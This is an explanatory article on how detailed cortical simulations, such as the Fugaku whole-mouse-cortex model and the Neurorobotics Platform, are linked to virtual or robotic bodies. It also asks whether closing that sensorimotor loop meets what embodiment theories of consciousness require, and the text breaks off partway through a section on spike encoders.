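# Cortical simulations in virtual and robotic bodies, and whether a body supplies what consciousness needs

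## Background: brain models, bodies and closed loops

A cortical simulation is a computer program that calculates the electrical activity of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, over time. Neuroscientists use these programs to test whether the anatomy and physiology they have measured are enough to produce the activity they record in animals. Most of the models have no body. A researcher prepares their input in advance, or a random number generator supplies it, and the model's activity does not affect the input it receives next. In a living animal, cortical activity usually does affect later input. When a mouse turns its head, for example, the image on its retinas shifts and its neck muscles send back new signals.

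Some groups have connected models of cortex, or of smaller nervous systems, to robots and simulated bodies. The practice is still uncommon. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that consistent integration with interactive environments was "not yet standard practice". The engineering question is how far these groups have closed the loop between a detailed model and a body, and what changed when they did. The philosophical question is whether a closed loop supplies what an isolated simulation lacks, according to theories that tie consciousness to a living and acting body.

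### What the program computes

A simulation program first builds the network by creating neurons and synapses, the connections through which neurons influence one another. It then advances time in small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond. At each step, it adds up the input reaching each neuron and updates that neuron's state. If the neuron fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse by which neurons signal, the program delivers it to the downstream neurons after a suitable delay.

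A common simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a single voltage V, which obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here I is the input current, R the resistance of the cell membrane, V_rest the voltage without input, and τ a time constant that sets how quickly V responds. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Suppose the resting and reset voltages are both −65 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts and the time constant is 10 milliseconds. A steady input that pushes the voltage towards −55 millivolts never makes the neuron fire. One that pushes it towards −45 millivolts makes the neuron fire every 14 milliseconds, or about 70 times a second.

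Modellers choose how much detail about real neurons to include. Some of the coarser models use rate units, each of which represents a whole population of neurons by its average firing rate and leaves out individual spikes. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain* (Ding, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2024) uses rate units to model 43 areas of the mouse cortex. Each area has two excitatory pools and one inhibitory pool, for a total of 129 units. After a half-second input to the primary visual cortex, frontal areas of the model could stay active for more than ten seconds.

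A point neuron, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, fires individual spikes but has no shape. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex with 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. The model includes only a one-square-millimetre patch of each area. On 32 graphics processors, one simulated second took about 15 seconds of computing, a real-time factor (simulated time divided by computing time) of about 0.07. The team estimates that its method could reach 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer. This is a projection from a randomly connected network of two populations, which is not a map of any brain.

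Biophysically detailed models keep the neuron's branching shape by dividing it into compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculate the flow of ions across the membrane. This takes a great deal of computing. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* (Dai, Gratiy and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of one patch of mouse primary visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons in the same positions and with the same connections. In the detailed version, some 50,000 neurons at the centre have compartments, and one simulated second took slightly over an hour on 384 processor cores. The version with point neurons throughout took about three minutes on a single core. Both versions produced firing rates and a selectivity for the direction of moving patterns similar to those recorded in mice, so the extra detail made little difference on these measures.

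### A mouse cortex in isolation

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle, the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo and several partner institutions presented a biophysically detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions, according to the Allen Institute's announcement, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, which shows it in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, a real-time factor of about 0.03. That is fast for a model of this kind, since factors of 0.001 or less are not unusual.

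The Fugaku model is a typical isolated simulation. It covers about ten million of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, and it has no eyes or limbs. According to Arkhipov, its connections also do not change with experience, it omits the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond), and its sensory input is not very detailed. He cautioned that although the run demonstrates technical feasibility, biological realism would take far more experimental data and model building.

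Richer sensory input would not by itself make the model less isolated. The visual cortex model that Dai and colleagues describe receives films, which are converted into spike trains by 17,400 filters standing in for cells of the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Users typically run the filters first and save the spikes to a file for reuse in later simulations. The model can therefore respond in detail to a moving scene, but its responses cannot change what it is shown. In *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, a version of this model also receives input from a random source that fires a thousand times a second and represents the influence of the rest of the brain. In *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex*, random spikes are the only external input to a network of 297,812 neurons, and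 they are enough to set off waves of activity across the simulated hemisphere.

Some of these studies concern signals that an animal normally produces by moving. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* uses the point-neuron version of the visual cortex model to study the sudden onset of visual flow, the movement of the scene across the eye. A running mouse causes much of its own visual flow, but in the model a stimulus file determines when the flow starts.

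### Open and closed loops

Four quantities are enough to state the difference between these simulations and an embodied one. Let x be the neural state, m the motor readout (the part of the neural activity that drives movement), b the state of the body and world, and s the sensory input. At each time step t:

- x(t) = F(x(t−1), s(t)): the neurons update from their previous state and the current input.
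- m(t) = R(x(t)): a readout converts neural activity into a motor command.
- b(t+1) = G(b(t), m(t)): the command, together with physics, changes the body and world.
- s(t+1) = H(b(t+1)): the sensors sample the result.

In a closed loop, all four equations operate, so s depends on earlier values of m. In an open loop, the input is a sequence u(t) that does not depend on m, such as a film, a recording or a stream of random spikes. The equation for the neurons can be the same in both cases. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) write the dynamics of a neural population as τ dh/dt = f(h) + s(t), where h is the population's activity. The equation does not specify the source of s.

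Loops inside the brain model do not count as closed loops here, because their signals do not pass through a body. Cortical neurons excite and inhibit one another in loops, and modellers rightly call some of these connections feedback. The visual cortex model also has a "feedback" input that represents a higher visual area. But none of this feedback changes the film the model is shown.

A researcher can therefore test whether a loop is closed by changing the motor output at one moment, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the later sensory input changes. The loop is closed only if it does. The test is easy in a simulation, because the researcher can restart the program from the same state with the same random numbers. A physical robot never repeats a trial exactly, so the comparison needs many trials.

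A loop can be closed for one sense and open for another. A robot's camera image may depend on its movements, for example, while its simulated touch neurons receive random spikes. Even when the input depends on movement, the model might not use that feedback. A robot that follows a fixed script changes its camera image with every step, but it would take the same steps with the lens covered. To detect this, a researcher also has to alter the input and check whether the motor output changes.

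### An eye, a light and a recording

In a simple example, an eye can turn left and right, and a light is 8 degrees to the right of where the eye points. The sensory input is the error, the angle between the eye's direction and the light. One population of neurons fires at 5 spikes per second for each degree of error, and the readout turns the eye by 0.1 degrees for each spike per second. At step 1 the error is 8 degrees, the population fires at 40 spikes per second, and the eye turns 4 degrees. That leaves an error of 4 degrees at step 2, which produces 20 spikes per second and a turn of 2 degrees. The error halves at every step, from 8 degrees to 4, then 2, then 1.

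Suppose someone records those four numbers, returns the eye to its starting point, and feeds the recording to the population in place of the live error. The neurons again fire at 40, 20, 10 and 5 spikes per second. If the eye is still attached to the readout, it makes the same turns, so the two runs match moment by moment in input, neural activity and movement.

The intervention test separates them. Hold the eye still during step 1, so that the first turn does not happen, and let it move freely afterwards. The sensory input is then as follows:

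| Step | Live feedback | Live feedback, first turn blocked | Replay | Replay, first turn blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8° | 8° | 8° | 8° |
| 2 | 4° | 8° | 4° | 4° |
| 3 | 2° | 4° | 2° | 2° |
| 4 | 1° | 2° | 1° | 1° |

With live feedback, the population receives the uncorrected error and makes up for the lost turn one step late. With the replay, the input continues as recorded, so by step 4 the population receives an error of 1 degree and fires accordingly, although the eye points 5 degrees away from the light.

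A larger model behaves in the same way, provided that the replay starts from the same neural state and uses the same random numbers. The closed-loop run and its open-loop replay can therefore have identical records, and differ in what would have happened if the model's output had been different. If experience depends only on the neural activity that actually occurs, the two runs must be alike in experience, whereas a theory that requires the world to respond to the agent's movements allows a difference between them.

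### Kinds of body

*The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of simulated animals, defines a biomechanical model as a realistic representation of an animal's body, with articulated joints, mass and physical contact with its surroundings. A neuromechanical model adds simulated neural dynamics that control the body. The review describes behaviour as the product of two feedback loops, one between nervous system and body and another between body and environment. A simulated animal closes the first loop if it senses the angles of its own joints. To close the second, it needs surroundings that it can see, smell or touch.

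Having a body does not guarantee either loop. Wang-Chen and Ramdya distinguish forward simulations, in which a controller generates the behaviour, from reverse simulations, in which researchers make the body repeat movements recorded from a real animal. Reverse simulation helps researchers estimate quantities that are hard to measure. One group replayed primates' reaching movements in a model of bones and muscles to estimate what the muscles' stretch sensors would have signalled. The sensory signals in such a study come from a detailed body, but they follow a recording, as in the replay to the eye.

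The bodies in closed-loop work differ in how much physics they include. With a physical robot, gravity and friction don't have to be simulated, but the brain model must run in real time. A model that takes 32 seconds to compute one second of activity cannot keep a robot from falling over. A physics simulator, which calculates forces, collisions and motion for a virtual body, can pause after every step until the brain model has caught up. It also permits interventions that are difficult or unethical in animals, such as cutting the spinal cord of a simulated lamprey. Game-like environments are simpler still, and the "body" may be a paddle whose position is a single number, with no mass or joints. Such a game passes the intervention test as long as moving the paddle changes what the model receives next, whereas the musculoskeletal model that repeats recorded reaches fails the test.

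Engineers have to write code to connect the neurons to any kind of body. They call each piece of this code a transfer function. It turns sensor readings into neural input, or neural activity into motor commands. The Neurorobotics Platform, a software system for connecting brain models to simulated robots, relies on transfer functions. The transfer function in the eye example is one multiplication, but a more elaborate one can do much of the controlling itself, which makes good behaviour weak evidence about the neurons.

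The motor command can act on motors or on muscles. In a motor-driven body it sets a turning force or a target angle at each joint. In a muscle-driven body it sets the activation of muscles, which can only pull. Almani and colleagues explain that a muscle's force depends on where it attaches to the bones and on the current state of the joint. Animals have more muscles than independent joint movements, so many patterns of activation produce the same motion and the controller must choose one. Muscles also contain sense organs called spindles, which lie alongside the muscle fibres and register stretch. A separate set of motor neurons adjusts how sensitive the spindles are. The nervous system can thus alter its own sensory input without moving the limb, which it could not do through a simple motor with an angle sensor.

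Few simulated bodies come close to this. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that body models often consist of rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs, and that water and air remain hard to simulate for animals that swim or fly. Modellers often leave properties such as actuator strength as free parameters because they are hard to measure. Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn against adjusting biological quantities, such as joint stiffness, just to make a simulation work better. When a virtual animal walks convincingly, such adjustments may be as responsible as its neural model.

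## What embodiment theories find missing in an isolated brain simulation

Many theories of consciousness explain experience solely in terms of the brain's own processing, so they do not rule out consciousness in a cortical model just because it lacks a body. Embodiment theories hold that experience depends on a body and its interactions with the world. If they are right, the Fugaku simulation of the mouse cortex lacks something necessary for experience, in addition to the biological detail it leaves out.

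Embodiment theories differ on what an isolated brain simulation lacks. Some require practical skill in using the senses, some a living body, and some a bodily state that the brain must regulate. Researchers who assess AI systems have proposed a weaker requirement, the ability to learn from the effects of one's own outputs. A robot arm might meet one of these requirements and none of the others.

### Three ways to depend on a body

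Experience could depend on a body in three ways, and each would give an engineer a different task.

- Developmental dependence: a growing brain needs a body because movement shapes its connections. Once the connections are in place, the brain could have the experience without the body. A model that had trained in a body and then lost it would qualify, and so would a model whose programmer had simply typed in the same connection strengths.
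- Continuing causal dependence: the brain needs signals from the body at every moment to keep its activity in the right state. Any source of the same signals would do. In the earlier example of the eye and the light, the replayed recording would be good enough for as long as it matched the live input.
- Constitutive dependence: the body, or its interaction with the world, is part of what the experience consists in. The replay would then fail even though the neurons fire identically, because no interaction is taking place.

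The philosopher Susan Hurley called merely causal dependence "instrumental". *Spreading the Joy?* (Clark, 2009) illustrates it with a turn of the head that brings something new into view. The movement changes what the person experiences, but the new experience may still consist entirely of the changed neural activity. Dependence is constitutive only if processes outside the brain are part of the machinery of the experience itself.

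Theories also differ on how much consciousness depends on the body. In *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz distinguishes the strong claim that a creature without the right connection to its surroundings would have no experience from the weak claim that its experience would have a different character. He also points out that "embodied" sometimes refers to the body outside the head and sometimes to the brain's representations of the body. A cortical model could contain representations of limbs without being connected to actual limbs.

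### Practical mastery of the senses

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) raise a difficulty for any theory that locates experience in neural activity. The eye and the ear both send the brain nerve impulses, and nothing in the impulses themselves makes some visual and others auditory. O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The engineers can no longer make sense of their dials and screens, but by pressing buttons and watching what changes, they can work out which signals come from the cameras and which levers move the arms.

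On O'Regan and Noë's account, vision is visual because of the rules by which movement changes the input, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. Some of these rules come from the sense organ. When the eye turns, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, and during a blink it goes blank. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other. Other rules come from the objects, whose visible sides change as the viewer walks around them. If the eye moves along a straight line, the pattern of stimulation stays the same. That would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so a perceiver could detect straightness without any particular neural code for it.

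A perceiver must also have practical mastery of the rules. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a missile that homes in on an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target's image moves to the right, and a working guidance system adjusts for this. A broken system still receives images from the camera but doesn't use them properly. To see, therefore, an animal must be exploring its surroundings in a way that these rules govern, and it must be using its mastery of them at that moment rather than merely having it. To be aware of what it sees, it must also use this mastery in thought and planning. A driver deep in conversation, for example, may follow the car ahead without being aware that it is red. O'Regan and Noë say that the same requirement would hold for a machine.

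Applied to an isolated cortical model, the argument is as follows:

1. To see is to explore the surroundings while exercising practical mastery of the ways in which movement changes sensory input.
2. An isolated model makes no movements that change its input, so it has nothing to explore and no such mastery to exercise.
3. Therefore it does not see, however closely its activity resembles that of a seeing animal's visual cortex.

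The argument applies even to the visual cortex models that receive films as input. It concerns only perception and leaves open whether an isolated model could have another kind of experience.

The dependence here is meant to be constitutive. O'Regan and Noë (2001) argue in *What it is like to see* that experience consists in a "give-and-take" with the environment, and that brain processes enable this exchange but do not generate experience. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, similarly describes perception as something we do, not something that happens in us. Yet Clark observes that in Noë's work the know-how behind the activity matters more than the activity itself. If know-how were sufficient, a model could acquire it in a body and keep it in its synapses after disconnection, and the dependence would be only developmental. The requirement that the know-how be in current use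 is meant to rule this out.

Exercising mastery does not require constant movement, however. O'Regan and Noë borrow the neuroscientist Donald MacKay's example of a person holding a bottle still. The hand soon receives very little stimulation, but the person continues to feel a bottle because the brain is prepared for what would happen if the hand slid towards the neck or the label. The intervention test for a closed loop checks only part of this mastery. A further test would have to show that the model is prepared for the changes its movements would cause.

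### A body that keeps itself going

Enactivism requires more than sensorimotor skill. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced it in 1991. The philosopher Michael Roberts identifies two founding claims, that cognition is continuous with the processes by which organisms regulate their own lives and that its nature depends strongly on the organism's body. The central concept is autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell, for example, makes the membrane and enzymes that maintain it.

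Self-production matters to enactivists because it gives a system its own standard of success and failure. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain that an organism's interactions with the world can succeed or fail because the organism must keep itself going. They ask of any artificial system whether it can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the criteria come from the system or from outside. A bacterium that fails to find food falls apart, whereas a chess program that loses has failed only by a criterion that people gave it.

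In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli distinguish state consciousness, the experience of something in particular such as a red patch, from creature consciousness, which is being conscious at all. They hypothesize that creature consciousness requires a whole self-sustaining organism, in which neural and non-neural parts continually regulate each other. They point out that active neurons draw extra blood to their own part of the brain, that hormones and immune cells take part in mood and pain, and that the brain structures that wakefulness depends on also regulate the body. A model of the cortex alone leaves out most of these processes.

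The enactivist argument can be put in three steps:

1. Being conscious at all is an activity by which a whole organism regulates its own life in its surroundings.
2. An isolated cortical model does not maintain itself. A computer and its operators keep it running, whatever its neurons do.
3. Therefore it is not conscious.

This is constitutive dependence in Prinz's strong form. It also implies that a camera and motors would not be enough, since a robot can close a sensorimotor loop without maintaining itself. Thompson and Cosmelli have in mind a body that resembles ours in functional organisation, in that it sustains itself and controls its own sensory contact with the world, but it need not be made of flesh. Whether a simulated body could do this is a separate dispute.

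### Regulating a condition that matters

A third group of theories starts from feelings. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example the "beast machine" theory of the neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of the paper's co-authors. According to the theory, the brain uses prediction to infer both what is happening outside, from the signals of the eyes and ears, and the body's internal state, such as heart rate and blood sugar. Sensing this internal state is called interoception. Seth holds that feelings such as pain, pleasure and mood are how we experience the brain's inferences about the body, and that they serve as control signals. When blood sugar falls, for instance, hunger drives the animal to eat. The aim is to keep the body within limits that suit the circumstances, which are different for an animal at rest and one running from a lion.

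The neurologist Antonio Damasio has a related theory. As Thompson and Cosmelli describe it, the nervous system continually maps the state of the body in structures that also help regulate the body, and a minimal feeling of self arises from that process.

Against an isolated cortical model, these theories support the following argument:

1. Feelings, the most basic experiences, arise when a brain senses the condition of its body in order to keep that body viable.
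2. An isolated model has no bodily condition to sense, and nothing that it does keeps one within limits.
3. Therefore it has no feelings and, if all other experience rests on feelings, no experience.

This demand overlaps with the enactivist one but is easier to meet, because a simulated animal could sense its energy reserve and look for food when the reserve ran low without producing any of its own parts. It is less clear whether the reserve would matter to the simulated animal. Chandaria and colleagues cite Bennett and others, who hold that information processing has no felt quality unless the system can cease to exist.

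These theories disagree about how consciousness depends on the body. Damasio suspected that a brain might have "some mind" if its nerves received realistic imitations of the body's signals, which suggests that the body is a continuing cause. But he doubted that the imitations could match the changes a real body undergoes in response to the brain's own evaluations. A recording can't respond to the brain either, so even if the body is only a cause, a brain model would in practice need bodily signals that respond to its activity in real time. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs goes further. Chandaria and colleagues report his view that the feeling of being alive belongs to the life process of the whole organism and is not a model computed by neurons, which makes the body part of what constitutes the feeling.

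The main objection comes from computational functionalism, the view that the right information processing is enough for consciousness on any hardware. A computational functionalist can accept everything Seth and Damasio say about animals and still hold, as Chandaria and colleagues put it, that bodily regulation is only how consciousness happened to evolve. Evidence from animals cannot easily settle this, because every animal has a body to regulate.

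### Goals, feedback and a model of one's own effects

In their 2023 report on consciousness in AI, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, including one for agency and one for embodiment. A system has the agency indicator if it learns from feedback and chooses its outputs to pursue goals. It has the embodiment indicator if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control. As Chandaria and colleagues note, this approach assumes computational functionalism, so neither indicator requires living tissue.

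The argument has a weaker conclusion than the other three:

1. If computational functionalism is true, a system that learns from feedback towards goals and models the effects of its outputs is a better candidate for consciousness than one that does neither.
2. An isolated cortical model gets no feedback on its outputs, and its outputs have no effects on its input that it could model.
3. Therefore it lacks two indicators of consciousness, although it may have others.

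Feedback from a body would not be enough to give a simulation learned predictions of how its movements change what it senses. An eye that turns towards a light has live feedback, but it only multiplies its error by a fixed number to set the size of each turn. It learns nothing, and it contains no prediction that a turn of 4 degrees will reduce the error by 4 degrees. The Fugaku model would have a similar problem in a robot because its connections are fixed.

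Prediction alone would not be enough either. Rafiee and Sutton discuss Goddu and colleagues' example of a system that learns the order of traffic lights and correctly predicts that yellow follows green. The system has not learned how to change the sequence, for instance by pressing the button at a crossing. A cortical model that learned to predict the next frame of a film would have the same limitation. To have the embodiment indicator, it must predict the effects of its own outputs.

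A body matters here chiefly because it gives the system experience to learn from and continuing feedback, so the dependence is developmental or causal. The indicators also leave open where the goals come from. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to obtain more, and the programmer usually defines the reward. Such a program can satisfy the agency indicator, but an enactivist would reply that its standard of success still comes from outside. Rafiee and Sutton find a structural resemblance between reinforcement learning and enactivism, with important elements missing or weakly developed.

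### The case for causal dependence only

The philosopher Ned Block describes the orthodox view as holding that nothing outside the brain is part of the minimal basis of experience. He objects that Noë's theory mistakes what causes experience for what constitutes it. Block argues that if the right neural pattern came about by any means, the experience would occur. A person may need a body and years of movement to develop that pattern, but these would still only be causes of the experience.

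Much of the argument is about how to interpret a few experiments. In one set, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues gave blind people a camera that drove an array of stimulators on the back or, in later versions, on the tongue. With practice, users could recognise shapes and duck when something flew towards them. Clark reports that the sensations seemed "quasi-visual" only after users had learned how moving the camera changed the stimulation. Noë takes this as evidence that sensorimotor patterns determine the quality of experience. Clark replies that the movement may only have trained neural systems that then produce the experience by themselves.

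Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, doubts that the users experienced anything visual. People can feel the surface of a road through a car, he notes, and the experience remains one of touch. He offers similar readings of two other experiments:

- Inverting lenses. People who wear lenses that swap left and right fumble at first and later reach for things correctly. Noë holds that their visual experience changes as they adapt. Prinz thinks that only their movements adapt, as when someone learns to comb their hair in a mirror, and he cites brain studies that locate the main changes outside the visual cortex.
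- Kittens in harness. In 1963, Held and Hein raised two kittens in darkness except for short periods in a lit room. One walked about, and its movements carried the other around in a cradle. Afterwards the passive kitten could not guide its paws by sight and took no notice of a visual drop. According to Prinz, the kitten could see, but had not learned what the sights meant for its body. He adds that no one had replicated the study and that the kittens soon recovered.

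Prinz argues that even if Noë were right about what the subjects experienced, constitutive dependence would not follow. A motion-sensitive lamp lights up only when something moves, but its light does not consist of movement. Prinz also points out that paralysed people can still see, and that two perfumes can smell different without calling for different actions.

Clark also argues that experience may depend on groups of neurons firing together with millisecond precision. The rest of the body, he says, is too slow to take part in events on that scale, so it can drive the neural activity that produces experience without being part of it.

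Clark and Prinz have the stronger argument about the experiments, since developmental dependence explains the results equally well. If the dependence is only causal, then training, suitable input or the right parameters could supply anything an isolated cortical model lacks. However, the experiments do not prove that neural activity is sufficient, because every subject had a living body throughout.

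### The enactivist reply

Thompson and Cosmelli base their reply on that last point. Studies that link brain activity to experience typically compare one content with another, such as a face with a house, in people who are already awake. Such studies show which neural activity makes the difference between the two experiences, but not what makes the person conscious at all. Prinz has objected that no one has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that this again concerns particular contents, whereas their hypothesis is about creature consciousness, or being conscious at all. They object to Clark's argument from speed on the same grounds, because the background state of being awake changes slowly. They add that fast neural events may be necessary for perception without being sufficient.

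In response to Clark's point about training, Hurley and Noë argue that even if a certain neural state is sufficient for the experience of an object looming closer, one can still ask why it goes with that experience and not another. Bach-y-Rita's users and sighted people may have similar experiences through different brain regions. Hurley and Noë say that one cannot tell from the neural data alone what the two cases have in common, and that an explanation has to mention the sensorimotor pattern.

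Thompson and Cosmelli also deny that the brain's contribution can be separated from the body's. On Block's view, we can imagine keeping the neural activity constant while removing the body. Thompson and Cosmelli use the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment to argue that anything able to keep a brain working normally would amount to another body. Clark considers this kind of entanglement the best argument for enactivism, though he thinks some empirical facts count against it. Hurley acknowledged that even if brain and body always vary together, the neural state might still determine the experience. Inseparability therefore shows that a purely neural explanation would be incomplete, but not that Block is wrong about what experience consists in.

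The argument loses more of its force when the brain is simulated. A living brain needs blood, hormones and a body that responds to it, but a program needs none of these, and a replay can reproduce the program's activity with no body attached. Simulations therefore routinely separate brain activity from a body, which Thompson and Cosmelli think is impossible in a living brain. They can still appeal to their claim about what consciousness is. They write that a stomach outside a body might go through all its usual internal states without digesting anything, and in their view a brain without a body would likewise not be experiencing anything. That comparison persuades only someone who already accepts that experience, like digestion, is something done with material from outside.

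### What neuroscientists have said about simulating a brain alone

The question of the body arose early in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme whose aims included simulating the human brain. In *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014), two of its members, the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, examined what brain simulation could be expected to achieve, from both a scientific and a philosophical view. Segerdahl (2014), a colleague of Evers at Uppsala, reports her view that a simulation is too limited if it ignores the brain's constant interaction with an environment that keeps changing it, and that it should instead simulate an "experienced brain". In Uppsala University's *Brain simulation raises questions*, Evers calls this "a daunting task", because much of a brain's experience comes from interaction with the rest of the body, which exists in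 a social world.

The concept of an experienced brain mainly expresses developmental dependence, the way a life has shaped the brain so far. The emphasis on constant interaction adds a cause that continues to act. Neither implies that the body is part of what makes up experience. According to Dudai and Evers, as reported in Medical Xpress' *Brain simulation raises questions* (2014), a computer can never be conscious if consciousness results from the organisation of biological matter in particular, but perhaps could be if organisation alone is enough. Adding a body to the simulation would not settle this question, because it concerns what the system is made of.

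*The coming decade of digital brain research* quotes a critical feature in *The Atlantic* on the Human Brain Project. The feature argues that brains, unlike planetary systems, are about something beyond themselves, and concludes that simulating the tissue alone is "do-able, but meaningless". The paper itself favours models that control virtual or physical bodies, as a way to study how brain structure and activity relate to performance. It also warns that such models are hard to check against biological data, because they develop in artificial settings that rarely match natural ones.

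The isolated models of mouse visual cortex reproduced recorded firing rates and direction selectivity without a body. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* therefore goes too far when it asserts that a simulated brain must interact with a rich, physically realistic environment to have any relevance to data from living beings. A body may still be necessary for reproducing activity that depends on what an animal is doing, and researchers can test that by comparing models with and without one.

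### The four demands as a checklist

1. Sensorimotor mastery. Do the model's movements change its sensory input in lawful ways, and does the model exercise a practical grasp of those changes while it perceives? The dependence is constitutive, so neither a replay nor past training in a body is enough.
2. Self-maintenance. Does the system's own activity keep the system in existence, and so give it a standard of success that no programmer chose? The dependence is constitutive, and applies to being conscious at all.
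3. Regulation of a body that matters. Does the model sense an internal bodily condition and act to keep it within limits on which the system's survival depends? The body is a continuing cause in some versions of the theory and constitutive in others. Both call for a live loop in practice.
4. Agency and a model of its own effects. Does the model learn from feedback in pursuit of goals, and does it predict how its outputs will change its inputs and use the prediction? The dependence is developmental or causal. A system that passes is a better candidate for consciousness, if computational functionalism is true.

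## The Neurorobotics Platform and its million-neuron mouse

All four demands require at least that a model's output can change something that then affects the model. Engineers in the Human Brain Project built the Neurorobotics Platform to give brain models such a connection through simulated bodies. In 2022 a group used it to attach a model of more than a million neurons to the forelimb of a virtual mouse. The model moved the limb but received no signals from it. Two smaller models on the same platform did receive signals from their bodies, but those signals didn't reach a simulated cortex in either case.

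### From the first virtual mouse to 2026

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 and led to EBRAINS, a digital research infrastructure for neuroscience (Amunts, DeFelipe and colleagues, *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation*, 2022). The platform's history starts with a virtual mouse that the project presented in 2015. In *Neurorobotics*, Knoll and Gewaltig describe how such a mouse senses touch. Each receptor on its skin and whiskers maps to the matching part of the simulated brain's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. They wanted a tool for testing theories of brain function. For example, a researcher could test competing theories of visual perception against the anatomy of a particular brain in a particular body.

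Gewaltig presented the first public version of the Neurorobotics Platform at a release event in 2016. *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* (Falotico, Vannucci and colleagues, 2017) describes this version, which ran basic experiments with simplified brain models. In one of the paper's three examples, a simulated humanoid robot used a model of the retina to follow a target with its eyes.

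At first the platform ran only on local computers or virtual machines, which limited the size of the brain model. Benedikt Feldotto and colleagues removed that limit in *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) by connecting the platform to Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer. In September 2026 the platform's website still offered the software for use online or on a local machine, though this doesn't show how many groups were using it.

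### One cycle, step by step

The platform combines two existing programs. NEST simulates the neurons, and Gazebo is the physics simulator. A third program, the Closed Loop Engine, keeps the two in step. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The engine tells both simulators to advance by the same amount of simulated time, such as 20 milliseconds. They run in parallel, each with the input it received at the end of the previous cycle.
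2. Whichever simulator finishes first waits for the other.
3. The transfer functions read both simulators and set the next input to each.
4. The engine starts the next cycle with these new values.

Neither simulator can respond to the other within a cycle, which delays feedback. Suppose each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds and some motor neurons fire during the first. At 20 milliseconds, a transfer function converts their spikes into a muscle command, and the muscle pulls during the second cycle. At 40 milliseconds, another transfer function reads the limb's new position, which affects the neurons from the third cycle onwards. The neurons therefore receive feedback from their own firing 20 to 40 milliseconds later. That is slow for some reflexes, such as those in the mouse's whisker system, where touch signals reach the motor neurons of the face in about 7.5 milliseconds.

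Falotico and colleagues give a short transfer function that takes a camera image, detects a colour in it and sets the rate of a random spike generator accordingly. To turn spikes into motor commands, transfer functions commonly use a leaky integrator, which works like an integrate-and-fire neuron that never reaches its threshold. Each incoming spike raises the integrator's voltage, which then decays, and the transfer function uses the voltage at that moment as a motor command.

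Users can also write a transfer function that runs from the robot's sensors straight to its motors, bypassing the brain model. They can then compare a neural controller with a conventional one in the same body and task, which helps show how much the neurons contribute.

### Why the body has to wait

A physical robot needs a brain model that runs in real time, so Falotico and colleagues see a choice between simplifying the model and simulating the body.

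For example, an object that falls from rest drops about 2 millimetres in 20 milliseconds. If the brain model needs 0.4 seconds to compute those 20 milliseconds, a real object will have dropped almost 80 centimetres before the next command arrives. A simulated object stops after 2 millimetres until the model has finished computing. The researcher has to wait, but in simulated time the command arrives as promptly as it would from a faster computer, and the neurons and the body behave the same way.

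Knoll and Gewaltig accept that this is a compromise, because computer models of robots and environments are still inaccurate, whereas a real robot includes all the complexity of the real world. They think the choice between the two depends on whether engineers can get the brain model to run efficiently in the robot, not on scientific considerations.

### The cost of stopping and starting

In *Closed Loop Interactions between Spiking Neural Network and Robotic Simulators*, Weidel, Djurfeldt and colleagues (2016) criticised an earlier link between NEST and robots because it stopped the neural simulator every few milliseconds, which takes time. Their alternative joins two existing communication systems: the Robot Operating System (ROS), through which the parts of a robot exchange messages, and the Multi-Simulation Coordinator (MUSIC), which passes data between neural simulators while they run.

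Robots send continuous signals and neurons send spikes, so small programs between the two systems translate. The simplest encoder takes a sensor reading I between −1 and 1 and makes a neuron fire regularly at the rate

v = v_min + (v_max − v_min)·(1 + I)/2

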